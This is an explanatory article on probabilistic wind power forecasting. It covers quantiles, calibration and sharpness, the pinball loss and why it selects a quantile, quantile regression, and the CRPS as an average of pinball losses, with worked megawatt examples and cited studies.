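# Probabilistic wind power forecasting with the pinball loss

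## What a probabilistic wind power forecast is and how it is judged

A wind power forecast estimates how much electricity a wind farm, or a region of them, will produce at a future time. The simplest kind, a point forecast, is a single number, such as 45 MW at noon tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible outputs, such as a 10% chance of 18 MW or less and a 10% chance of more than 76 MW. Grid operators and electricity traders want probabilistic forecasts because a 30 MW shortfall rarely costs them the same as a 30 MW surplus, and they can't weigh the two risks using a single number.

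### Why the output is uncertain

The uncertainty starts with the weather. Day-ahead forecasts rely mainly on numerical weather prediction (NWP), a computed weather forecast. The predicted wind differs from the actual wind, and the predictions are for points on a grid, not for the turbines themselves. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026), a study of all nine Belgian offshore farms, gives a typical grid spacing of 7 to 12 km, while offshore turbines stand about 1 km apart. Turbines also slow the wind for those behind them, an effect that weather models leave out.

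The error in the forecast wind speed then becomes an error in forecast power through the power curve, which relates wind speed to a turbine's output. A turbine produces nothing below the cut-in speed, around 3 or 4 metres per second. Above that speed, output climbs steeply until it reaches the turbine's rated power at roughly 12 metres per second. Output then stays constant up to the cut-out speed, often 25 metres per second, where the turbine shuts down to prevent damage.

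In the middle of its power curve, an imaginary 100 MW farm produces 15 MW more for each extra metre per second of wind. If the forecast wind is 9 metres per second and the real wind is 10, the power forecast is wrong by 15 MW, but if the forecast is 18 and the real wind is 19, the power forecast has no error. Lange and Focken (2006) derived a formula for this effect, in which the spread of the power error is approximately the spread of the wind speed error multiplied by the local slope of the power curve.

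That approximation works best where the curve is close to a straight line. Near the ends, the errors also become lopsided. When the forecast wind is just below cut-in, output can't fall below zero but it can rise, so most outcomes are near zero, with a long tail upwards. Just above rated speed, the tail runs downwards. A symmetric bell curve fits neither case. When Bruninx and colleagues tried one on a day with wind near cut-in, its intervals included negative power.

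In the Belgian data, forecasts were much less accurate on the flat top of the power curve than on the flat bottom. The most accurate model had a mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and outcome) of 0.6% of capacity when the forecast wind was below cut-in speed, 8.9% on the slope, and 8.2% between rated and cut-out speed. This is probably because a day-ahead forecast can easily overestimate the wind speed by a few metres per second, in which case the actual speed falls on the slope.

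Those percentages are of installed capacity. Forecasters conventionally divide power and errors in power by a farm's capacity so that they can compare farms of different sizes. The Belgian farms average about 250 MW, so a 1% error there is about 2.5 MW, compared with 0.21 MW at a 21 MW farm. Differences between sites still affect the comparison, because a farm that spends many hours below the cut-in wind speed will show a low average error even if its forecasts are ordinary.

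### Hours ahead and a day ahead

A wind farm's current output is the best predictor of its output over the next few minutes or hours, because wind conditions persist for a while. Beyond roughly four to six hours, and sometimes after only two, forecasts based on numerical weather prediction (NWP) are more accurate than those based on recent measurements alone.

Grid operators use short-horizon forecasts to balance supply and demand in real time. Traders use day-ahead forecasts to bid into the electricity market, and system operators use them to decide which power stations should run. In Belgium the day-ahead market closes at noon, so a bid covers the period from about 12 to 36 hours ahead.

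Many systems combine weather forecasts with recent power measurements. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007) used one in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* for Klim, a 21 MW wind farm in northern Denmark. It received a new weather forecast every six hours and a new power measurement every hour, and it forecast power up to 43 hours ahead. For forecasts one hour ahead, the ranges meant to contain the actual power 90% of the time had an average width of 19% of capacity, or about 4 MW. The ranges were wider for forecasts further ahead.

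### Quantiles, intervals and distributions

Most such forecasts are built from quantiles. The quantile at level τ, where τ lies between 0 and 1, is the value that the outcome will be at or below with probability τ. Suppose the forecast for the imaginary 100 MW farm at noon tomorrow has quantiles of 18 MW at level 0.1, 45 MW at level 0.5 (the median) and 76 MW at level 0.9. Then the forecast probability that the farm will produce 18 MW or less is 10%.

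Two quantiles make a prediction interval. The range from 18 to 76 MW is an 80% interval, since it leaves out 10% of the probability on each side. Statisticians call an interval *central* when the probabilities left out on each side are equal. The name can mislead a little because, in a lopsided distribution with a median of 2 MW and a mean of 5 MW, a narrow central interval may not contain the mean, which many point forecasts estimate.

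A 90% prediction interval can be very wide, while a 50% interval misses the actual output half the time. Pinson and colleagues cite 75 to 85% as a reasonable compromise but prefer to avoid the choice by giving the whole predictive distribution, the full set of probabilities for the possible outputs at one future time. In practice, forecasters often give this distribution as a list of quantiles. The Klim forecasts used 18 quantiles, from level 0.05 to level 0.95 in steps of 0.05, without the median.

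### Calibration and the reliability diagram

It is hard to show that a single probabilistic forecast is wrong. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of an output between 1 and 1.6 MW and the farm produces 0.9 MW, the stated probability may still be correct, because the output should fall outside a 50% interval half the time. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether it does.

To check the quantile at level 0.1, the evaluator counts the hours in which the output was at or below the forecast quantile. The share of such hours is the quantile's coverage, which should be close to 10%, or about 100 hours in 1,000. An interval's coverage is the share of hours in which the output falls inside the interval. For 80% intervals, that should be about 800 hours in 1,000, whether a given hour's interval runs from 18 to 76 MW or from 0 to 6 MW. A forecast whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies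 has good calibration, which many wind papers call reliability.

A reliability diagram plots the observed coverage on the vertical axis against the stated level on the horizontal axis, for all levels at once. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The made-up figures below illustrate typical faults. Each of the first three rows gives the share of hours with output at or below the forecast quantile.

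| | Calibrated | Too narrow | Too wide | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0.1 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 17% |
| Level 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Level 0.9 | 90% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Inside the 80% interval | 80% | 68% | 90% | 78% |

Distributions that are too narrow put the low quantiles too high and the high quantiles too low, so the line starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Distributions that are too wide do the reverse. If every quantile is too high, the whole line lies above the diagonal. In the last column, the interval holds 78% of outcomes, close to the intended share, but 17% fall below it and only 5% above. This is why Pinson and colleagues insist on checking both ends of an interval separately.

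Their own diagrams instead plot the gap between stated and observed coverage, which makes small faults easier to see. In their example, the 0.6 quantile covered 59.1% of outcomes, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. No gap reached 2 points, but the pattern across levels indicated that the distributions were slightly too narrow. Averaging the gaps would have hidden this pattern, because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

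Averages over all weather can hide much more than that. At Klim, Pinson and colleagues compared two ways of producing quantiles, and both looked well calibrated over the whole record. But when they sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups by predicted power, the gaps between stated and observed probabilities in the second-lowest group reached 16 percentage points for one method and 10 for the other. The point forecasts in that group were between about 0.3 and 0.9 MW. The errors were small in megawatts, because the low quantiles there are all close to zero and a tiny shift changes their coverage a lot. Still, someone who took the stated probabilities literally on calm days would have been misled.

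The count needs more data because wind forecast errors persist from one hour to the next. Misses therefore come in runs, and 1,000 consecutive hours provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would. A gap of one or two percentage points between the nominal and observed rates may be noise. Pinson and colleagues point out that this correlation invalidates the usual significance tests for forecasts more than one step ahead.

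### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose that over many years the 100 MW farm has produced 1 MW or less in 10% of hours and 85 MW or less in 90% of them. A forecaster could issue that long-run distribution every day, with an 80% interval of 1 to 85 MW, without checking the weather. As long as the climate and the farm stay the same, about 80% of outputs will fall inside the interval. The forecast is calibrated, but it gives a trader no information specific to the day ahead.

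Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared it with an ideal forecast in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a "state of the atmosphere" μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the correct long-run spread. Standard calibration histograms were essentially flat for both, as they should be for calibrated forecasts, but the ideal forecaster's 80% interval is about 2.6 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 3.6.

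Forecasts also differ in sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distribution is, regardless of whether it is right. The usual measure is the average width of the prediction intervals. If one forecaster's 80% intervals for the farm average 35 MW and another's average 50 MW, the first is sharper. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, because a forecaster can issue an interval 1 MW wide however uncertain the output is.

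Gneiting and colleagues combined the two properties in a widely adopted principle, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. The predictive distribution should be as narrow as the available information allows while its probabilities remain correct. They conjectured a link between this principle and ideal forecasts, but the link depends heavily on the kind of calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a proof for a strict kind, autocalibration, which means that whenever a particular distribution is forecast, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest also has the lowest average loss. Sharpness here means a low expected loss under the forecast's own distribution, which need not match interval width exactly.

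### One number for both

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a user often has to choose between one that is a little better calibrated and one that is a little sharper. Scoring rules handle this by giving each pair of forecast and outcome a single number, but forecasters can game a poorly chosen rule. If the score counted only how often the interval contained the outcome, a forecaster could get the best score by publishing 0 to 100 MW every day.

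A proper scoring rule takes away the reward for that. Write *S*(*F*, *y*) for the penalty on a forecast distribution *F* when the outcome is *y*. The rule is proper if, whenever the outcomes really come from a distribution *G*, the expected penalty for forecasting *G* is no greater than for forecasting anything else:

E[*S*(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*F*, *Y*)] for every *F*, where *Y* follows *G*.

A score is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports *G*, the distribution they believe. A score for a single quantile can also be proper. A forecaster who believes that the farm's quantile at level 0.1 is 18 MW can't expect to improve such a score by reporting 10 MW or 25 MW instead. The pinball loss, which penalises misses above and below a quantile at different rates, is proper for a single quantile, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is proper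 for a whole distribution.

The Klim comparison shows why such scores are used. For the 50% intervals, adapted resampling looked both better calibrated and sharper than adaptive quantile regression, but adaptive quantile regression had the better proper score. Pinson and colleagues trusted the score because reading the diagrams involves judgement. Adaptive quantile regression also did better over all 18 quantiles, but only slightly, with a summed loss of 0.64 against 0.65. The total didn't show where the advantage came from, so the researchers had to go back to the diagrams and sort the forecasts by predicted power.

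### From point forecasts to quantiles

Short-term wind forecasting tools date back to around 1990 in Denmark. In 2007, most methods still gave users only a point forecast. Developers commonly fitted these methods by least squares, which makes the forecast an estimate of the mean.

Quantile regression dates from 1978 and estimates a chosen quantile instead of the mean. Researchers began applying it to wind power in the early 2000s. Bremnes (2004), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression*, estimated the quantiles of output directly from the predicted wind speed and direction, giving more weight to past cases that resembled the current forecast. Giebel and Denhard (2017), in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, describe his Norwegian test case, which used the HIRLAM weather model. The upper and lower quantiles were closer together than those of climatology, so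 the forecasts carried information about the particular day.

In *Using Quantile Regression to Extend an Existing Wind Power Forecasting System*, Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen (2006) took another approach, which they had first presented at a conference in 2004. They applied quantile regression to the errors of an existing point forecasting system, so an operator could add probabilities without replacing that system. Møller, Nielsen and Madsen soon produced a version that adapts as new measurements arrive, which was the adaptive quantile regression in the Klim comparison.

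Bruninx and colleagues now describe quantile regression as the leading approach in renewable energy forecasting. Its use outside research has lagged. The international group that works on wind forecasting practice says in IEA Wind's *annual report 2025 task 51* that the gap between academic knowledge and industry adoption is "still large". The group's guidance for companies now comes with free example code for checking probabilistic forecasts against their wind farms' actual output.

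## How the pinball loss selects a quantile

For a forecast *q* of the quantile at level τ and an outcome *y*, the pinball loss is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and

(1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

Suppose the forecast quantile at level 0.9 for the imaginary 100 MW farm is 76 MW. If the farm produces 86 MW, the forecast was 10 MW too low and the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 MW. If the farm produces 66 MW, the forecast was 10 MW too high and the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 MW. At level 0.1 the weights are swapped. At level 0.5 they are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

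Many papers use a single expression instead. With *u* for the outcome minus the forecast, *y* − *q*, the loss is

ρ(*u*) = *u*(τ − 1{*u* < 0}),

where 1{*u* < 0} equals 1 if *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. The bracket is τ when *u* is positive and τ − 1 when *u* is negative, so the product is never below zero. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, a paper on road traffic, give both forms. The graph is a lopsided V, rather like a tick, which is why statisticians also call this the check loss. The two weights can represent a trader's unequal costs for surpluses and shortfalls, but they select a quantile whatever their origin.

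### Why the minimum is at the quantile

The forecaster has to choose *q* before seeing the outcome, so what matters is the expected loss. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the outcome is at or below *q*, and assume for now that the outcome has a smooth density *f*. The expected loss is

τ ∫ (*y* − *q*) *f*(*y*) d*y* over outcomes above *q*, plus (1 − τ) ∫ (*q* − *y*) *f*(*y*) d*y* over outcomes below *q*.

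Raising *q* slightly shortens every distance in the first integral and lengthens every distance in the second. The derivative, which Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, works out term by term, is therefore

−τ[1 − *F*(*q*)] + (1 − τ)*F*(*q*) = *F*(*q*) − τ.

The derivative of the expected pinball loss with respect to the forecast *q* is zero when *F*(*q*) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile at level τ. The second derivative is the density *f*(*q*), which can't be negative, so this point is a minimum.

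At level 0.9, raising the forecast by 1 MW reduces the loss by 0.9 MW for each outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.1 MW for each outcome below it. The condition is met when these changes cancel, which happens when nine outcomes fall below the forecast for every one above, or 90% below.

A wind farm can produce exactly zero power for many hours. Suppose that in certain weather the 100 MW farm has a 15% chance of producing nothing. Then *F* jumps from 0 to 0.15 at zero output, and no value of *q* gives *F*(*q*) = 0.1. The expected loss still has its minimum at 0 MW, since its slope is −0.1 to the left of zero and at least 0.05 to the right. So 0 MW is the correct quantile at level 0.1 even though 15% of outcomes are at or below it, and calibration checks have to allow for this.

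The opposite case is a gap in the distribution. If a storm is equally likely to leave the farm at 100 MW or shut it down, every forecast of the median from 0 to 100 MW has the same expected loss of 25 MW. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) proves that the values with the lowest expected loss are exactly the quantiles at level τ, whether or not the distribution is smooth. When there are several, the usual convention is to take the smallest.

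### An example with five outputs

Suppose the farm produced 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 MW in five comparable hours, and a forecaster wants the 0.7 quantile. The table shows the total loss over the five hours for four candidate forecasts, including the mean, 42 MW.

| Forecast | Loss from outputs above | Loss from outputs below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 0.7 × (30 + 60) = 63 | 0.3 × (20 + 10) = 9 | 72 |
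| 42 MW | 0.7 × (18 + 48) = 46.2 | 0.3 × (32 + 22 + 12) = 19.8 | 66 |
| 60 MW | 0.7 × 30 = 21 | 0.3 × (50 + 40 + 30) = 36 | 57 |
| 90 MW | 0 | 0.3 × (80 + 70 + 60 + 30) = 72 | 72 |

The total pinball loss is lowest at a forecast of 60 MW. When the forecast is between 30 and 60 MW, three outputs are below it and two are above, so each extra megawatt changes the total loss by 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.5. Between 60 and 90 MW, four outputs are below the forecast and one is above, so each extra megawatt adds 4 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.5. The total loss therefore falls by 15 between 30 and 60 MW and increases by 15 between 60 and 90 MW.

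Four of the five outputs, or 80%, are at or below 60 MW. With five values, the share changes in steps of 20 percentage points, and 60 MW is the first value at which it reaches 70%. The same value is the only one that minimizes the loss for every level between 0.6 and 0.8. At exactly 0.6, the slope of the loss between 30 and 60 MW is zero, so every value in that range minimizes it.

### Medians, means and expectiles

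The size of the largest output did not affect those slopes. If it had been 100 MW instead of 90 MW, the total loss at 60 MW would have been 64 instead of 57, but the loss at every other forecast up to 90 MW would also have risen by 7, so 60 MW would still have had the lowest loss. Changing an output changes the quantile only if that output is the quantile itself or moves to the other side of it. For this reason, Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, describes quantiles as "inherently local".

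Unlike the pinball loss, squared error has a derivative proportional to the distance between forecast and outcome, so its best forecast balances the total distances above and below it, rather than the counts. At the mean of 42 MW, the distances to the two higher outputs add up to 66 MW, and so do the distances to the three lower ones. Changing any one output, however far it is from the mean, therefore changes the best forecast.

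Weighting the squared errors asymmetrically does not produce a quantile either. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, studied a loss of τ*u*² when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − τ)*u*² when it is below. The value that minimises it is called an expectile, and at level 0.5 it is the mean. For the five outputs, the expectile at level 0.7 solves

0.7 × [(60 − *e*) + (90 − *e*)] = 0.3 × [(*e* − 10) + (*e* − 20) + (*e* − 30)],

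which gives about 53.5 MW. The next table shows what happens to each summary if someone records the 90 MW output as 900 MW by mistake.

| | Correct data | 90 MW recorded as 900 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| Quantile at level 0.7 | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Mean | 42 MW | 204 MW |
| Expectile at level 0.7 | 53.5 MW | 350.5 MW |

High and low quantiles are robust to such errors only when enough data lie beyond them. The 0.9 quantile of these five values is the largest value, so the typing error would raise it from 90 MW to 900 MW.

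The expectile loss has no kink, which Powell and Newey valued because it made the estimates much simpler to calculate, and it always has a single minimiser, as *Circular Expectiles* (2026) notes. But *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) lists expectiles' lack of an intuitive interpretation and their sensitivity to outliers among their weaknesses. The lack of an intuitive interpretation is probably the bigger problem for a grid operator. The probability that output falls below the 0.7 expectile depends on the shape of the distribution, so the operator cannot infer a definite level of risk from the number 0.7 alone.

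The power curve also maps each quantile of wind speed to the same quantile of power, but it doesn't generally map mean speed to mean power. Arellano shows that for any function that never decreases, the quantile of the transformed variable is the transformed quantile. If the median wind speed is 13 metres per second and the imaginary farm reaches its rated 100 MW at 12, the median power is 100 MW. The mean power is lower, because speeds below 12 reduce output and higher speeds can't raise it above 100 MW. The rule fails once speeds above cut-out become likely, because the curve then drops to zero.

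### From one quantile to quantile regression

A forecaster wants a different quantile for each weather forecast, and sorting past outputs no longer works, because hardly any two hours have the same predicted wind speed, direction and temperature. Minimisation still works. Let *x* stand for the inputs and *g*(*x*) for the forecast quantile. Quantile regression chooses, from some family of functions, the *g* with the smallest total loss over the past hours:

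minimise Σ ρ(*yᵢ* − *g*(*xᵢ*)).

In the simplest case, *g* is a straight line, *a* + *bx*, where *x* is the predicted wind speed, and fitting it means choosing *a* and *b*.

According to Koenker, Boscovich and Laplace used the median version in the 18th century, minimising sums of absolute errors, and Edgeworth analysed asymmetric weights for a single quantile in 1888. As far as Koenker knows, nobody thought of combining the two ideas until he and Gilbert Bassett began work in the mid-1970s. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the minimisation from a single sample to the linear model and worked out how the estimates vary from one large sample to another. The problem is a linear programme, because each error splits into a positive part with weight τ and a negative part with weight 1 − τ, so standard algorithms from the 1940s onwards can solve it.

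### Coverage on the training data

Bassett and Koenker started from the observation that a linear fit with an intercept automatically has nearly the right coverage on the data used to fit it. The reason is the same balance of counts. Suppose the best line has *N* of the *n* training points strictly below it and *M* points exactly on it. Shifting the whole line up a little saves τ for each point above it and adds 1 − τ for each point on or below it. Since the line is already the best one, the shift can't reduce the total, which means that *N* + *M* is at least τ*n*. Shifting the line down shows in the same way that *N* is at most τ*n*. Together,

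*N*/*n* ≤ τ ≤ (*N* + *M*)/*n*.

A line with two coefficients normally passes through at most two points, so with 1,000 hours and a level of 0.9, between 898 and 900 points must lie strictly below it. This is true even if the line describes the data terribly, because the argument requires only that the intercept can move freely.

Good coverage on the training data is therefore weak evidence of good coverage in particular weather conditions. Fitting the slope adds one more constraint, that the misses can't have a linear trend with wind speed. Suppose a third of the hours have a predicted speed of 5 metres per second, a third 10 and a third 15, and the line for level 0.9 covers 95%, 80% and 95% of outcomes in the three groups. The average is 90% with no linear trend, so this line could be the best fit. In moderate wind, though, the output exceeds the forecast twice as often as it should. A straight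 line fitted to a curved relationship can easily produce this pattern.

A forecaster who knows which conditions matter can add an input that equals 1 in moderate wind and 0 otherwise. The counts then have to balance within that group as well. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) derives this as a general condition for any set of inputs. But if the weather inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every possible input, whatever the true distribution, would have to issue infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time. Useful guarantees therefore need either coarser groups or assumptions about the distribution.

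The counting argument also doesn't apply to new hours, because the forecaster fitted the line to the old ones. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) simulated a truly linear relationship with 90 inputs and only 300 training points. At level 0.9, more than 20% of new outcomes exceeded the forecast, instead of the intended 10%. A fit with 91 coefficients typically passes through 91 of the training points, but new points are unlikely to lie on it.

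### How closeness in loss limits the error

If each weather input has a single quantile at level τ, the function that returns this quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss of all functions of the inputs. Any other function with the same expected loss differs from it only on a set of inputs with zero probability. To approximate this function, a forecaster needs a flexible enough family of functions and enough data from the same conditions. With a less flexible family, the fit approaches the lowest loss available within that family. A model that uses only wind speed can at best find the quantile given wind speed, which may be a much less sharp forecast than the quantile given speed and direction.

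No real model reaches the minimum exactly, so it matters how far a nearly minimal loss can be from the true quantile. Write *q*\* for the true quantile. At a distance *s* above it, the slope of the expected loss is *F*(*q*\* + *s*) − τ, which for a smooth distribution is the probability of an outcome between *q*\* and *q*\* + *s*. Adding up these slopes gives an exact formula from Steinwart and Christmann for the extra loss of a forecast that is *t* too high:

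extra loss = ∫ P(*q*\* < *Y* < *q*\* + *s*) d*s*, for *s* from 0 to *t*.

If the density near the quantile is a constant *f*, a forecast that misses the quantile by *t* adds *ft*²/2 to the expected loss. Small errors therefore increase the loss very little. For a farm whose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 MW, *f* is 0.01 per MW and the quantile at level 0.9 is 90 MW. The expected loss at 90 MW is 4.5 MW. A forecast of 80 MW has an expected loss of 5 MW, only 11% higher, although its coverage is 80% instead of 90%. A forecast that is 3 MW too low increases the loss by 1%.

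Steinwart and Christmann turn the formula into a general bound. In the usual case, the distance between a forecast function and the true quantile function is at most a constant times the square root of the extra loss. The outcomes must be bounded, as wind power is, and there must be enough probability close to the quantile. Specifically, for every sufficiently short distance *s*, the probability within *s* of the quantile on each side must be at least some constant times *s*. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) uses a bound of the same form, with the mean squared distance at most a constant times the extra loss.

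The square-root relationship between the extra loss and the error bound depends on the distribution. If the density falls linearly to zero at the quantile, the square root becomes a cube root, so a small extra loss allows a larger error. If the quantile is a value with positive probability, the bound is tighter, and the error is at most proportional to the extra loss. For example, the farm with a 15% chance of zero output has a quantile of zero at level 0.1, and a forecast of 2 MW would raise the expected loss by at least (0.15 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.1 MW.

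Steinwart and Christmann also calculate how quickly the error shrinks with more data for support vector machines, which fit flexible functions while penalising complexity. In favourable conditions, including a true quantile function that the model can represent, halving the bound on the error takes between four and sixteen times as many observations, depending on how complex the family of functions is. The calculation assumes independent observations, but consecutive hours at a wind farm are not independent, so wind power forecasts probably need more data than this.

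These bounds apply only to an average over all weather conditions. In the example with outputs spread evenly from 0 to 100 MW, an extra loss of 1% could mean a forecast that is 3 MW too low in every hour. It could also mean a forecast that is perfect in 99% of hours and 30 MW too low in the remaining 1%. In those hours, only 60% of outcomes would fall at or below the forecast 0.9 quantile.

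## From separate quantiles to a full distribution

A forecast for one hour usually has several quantiles, and the simplest way to judge them together is to add up their pinball losses. The imaginary 100 MW farm has forecast quantiles of 18, 45 and 76 MW at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If it produces 86 MW, the losses are 6.8, 20.5 and 9 MW, or 36.3 MW in total.

This sum rewards narrow forecasts, although its formula contains no width term. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) doubles the summed pinball loss of the two ends of a central interval. The result equals the interval's width times the probability left outside it, plus twice the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. The 80% interval from 18 to 76 MW therefore adds 0.2 × 58 = 11.6 MW to this doubled loss every hour. An output of 86 MW misses the interval by 10 MW and adds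 another 20 MW.

### The CRPS as an average of pinball losses

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers every level at once, though its usual definition contains no quantiles. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability of an output at or below *z*, and let 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equal 1 if the outcome *y* is at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

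On a graph, *F* climbs gradually from 0 to 1, while the other function jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between them. It is measured in megawatts, and a lower score is better.

Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, derived the link to the pinball loss. If *q*(τ) is the forecast quantile at level τ and ρ is the pinball loss at that level, then

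CRPS(*F*, *y*) = 2 ∫ ρ(*y* − *q*(τ)) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The derivation uses a substitution and integration by parts. You can also see the result by cutting the megawatt scale into thin slices and working out how much each slice adds to the pinball losses.

Take a slice at *z*, above the outcome. The quantiles that lie beyond it are those with levels above *F*(*z*), and each of them pays for the slice at the rate 1 − τ. Over all those levels the payments come to

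∫ (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − *F*(*z*))²/2, for τ from *F*(*z*) to 1.

For a slice at *z* below the outcome, the quantiles below the slice have levels up to *F*(*z*) and add loss at the rate τ. Integrating over those levels gives *F*(*z*)²/2. This amount and the one for a slice above the outcome are each half the squared gap in the CRPS, so adding up the slices gives half the CRPS. The argument also works for distributions that aren't smooth, such as the forecast for a farm with a 15% chance of producing nothing.

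The two ways of calculating the CRPS agree for a point forecast. Suppose the forecast puts all its probability on 60 MW and the farm produces 70 MW. The two distribution functions differ by 1 from 60 to 70 MW and by 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is 10 MW, the absolute error. In the quantile version, every quantile is 60 MW, so the loss at level τ is 10τ MW. The average over all levels is 5 MW, and doubling it gives 10 MW again.

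This property lets forecasters compare point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale. Laio and Tamea did so for the flow of the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, during a flood in November 2002. Their probabilistic forecast for six hours ahead had a CRPS of 23.6 cubic metres per second. When they kept only its median, the score rose to 31.1.

Some papers drop the factor 2. Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation*, averaged the plain pinball loss over 99 levels at ten wind farms and reported 0.042 as a share of capacity. The corresponding CRPS is about 0.084. Laio and Tamea put the 2 inside the loss function instead. Anyone comparing scores from two papers has to check first how each handles the factor.

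### What the choice of levels does

In practice, forecasters replace the integral with an average over a finite list of levels, which can change the score. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the forecast is exactly that distribution, the expected pinball loss at each level is the height of the bell curve at that quantile. This height is 0.399 at the median and 0.175 at levels 0.1 and 0.9.

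| Levels scored | Twice the mean expected loss |
|---|---|
| 9 levels, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.617 |
| 19 levels, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.591 |
| 99 levels, 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.570 |
| All levels (the CRPS) | 0.564 |

Every row uses the same forecast. The nine-level score is 9% above the CRPS because the average leaves out the extreme levels, where the losses are smallest. Multiplying the sum of the losses by the level spacing of 0.1, instead of dividing it by nine, gives 0.556, which is slightly too low. Scores are comparable only if they use the same levels. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) reports that the approximation was very good in a numerical test with more than 20 levels, and *CRPS Learning* (2021) calls all 99 percentiles a popular choice.

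When quantile levels are unevenly spaced, their pinball losses need unequal weights, because equal weights would give too much influence to the parts of the distribution where the levels are close together. Suppose a forecast has quantiles at 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The median represents the levels from 0.375 to 0.625, a range of 0.25, while the quantile at 0.05 represents a narrower range. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses the trapezium rule to weight each loss by its share of the range.

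A bigger problem is that an objective covering levels 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't score the outer tails at all. If the quantile at level 0.9 is 76 MW, the training loss is the same whether the remaining 10% of the probability lies between 76 and 80 MW or stretches to 100 MW. Even the full CRPS is not very sensitive to the tails. In the normal example, the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 make up a fifth of the range but contribute only about 7% of the expected score.

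### Filling the gaps between quantiles

Some users need more than the listed quantiles. An operator may want the probability of producing more than 60 MW, or the quantile at level 0.02. The usual solution is to join neighbouring quantiles with straight lines. Between 45 MW at level 0.5 and 76 MW at level 0.9, the line reaches 60 MW at a level of about 0.69, so the chance of more than 60 MW is about 31%.

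A straight line spreads the probability evenly between two quantiles, so the density jumps at each listed quantile. This is crude, but the jumps matter little when there are many levels. Straight lines also make the CRPS of the rebuilt distribution easy to calculate. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a general prediction model for tables of data, calculates the integral exactly on each straight piece.

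Below the lowest listed level and above the highest, there is no pair of quantiles to join, so the forecaster has to assume a shape. Wind power has known limits, which can serve as endpoints. For example, a straight line from 0 MW at level 0 to 18 MW at level 0.1 gives a quantile of 3.6 MW at level 0.02. This is a reasonable guess, but the model was not trained at that level. For quantities without a fixed upper limit, forecasters often use a tail model from extreme value theory. For wind speed, *A spliced Gamma-Generalized Pareto model for short-term extreme wind speed probabilistic forecasting* (2018) uses a gamma distribution for ordinary speeds and attaches a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold. Raising the threshold makes the tail model more accurate but leaves fewer observations to fit it.

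### Zero output and full capacity

The distribution of wind power also has lumps of probability at zero and at full capacity. Quantiles can represent these without special treatment because several quantiles can share a value. In light wind, the quantiles at the lowest levels can all be 0 MW, and in strong wind, those at the highest levels can all equal full capacity.

Fitted quantiles can fall outside the limits. A straight line, for example, might give −3 MW at level 0.1 on a calm day. Replacing negative quantiles with 0 MW and quantiles above capacity with the capacity itself fixes this and can't increase the pinball loss. Output is never negative, so raising the forecast from −3 to 0 MW brings it closer to every possible output and reduces the loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 MW.

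Interpolation can still misstate the probability of zero output. Suppose the quantiles are 0 MW at level 0.1 and 4 MW at level 0.2. The true probability of zero output could be anywhere from 10% to just under 20%, but a straight line between the two points implies exactly 10%. A forecaster who needs this probability can add more quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.2 or estimate the probability with a separate model.

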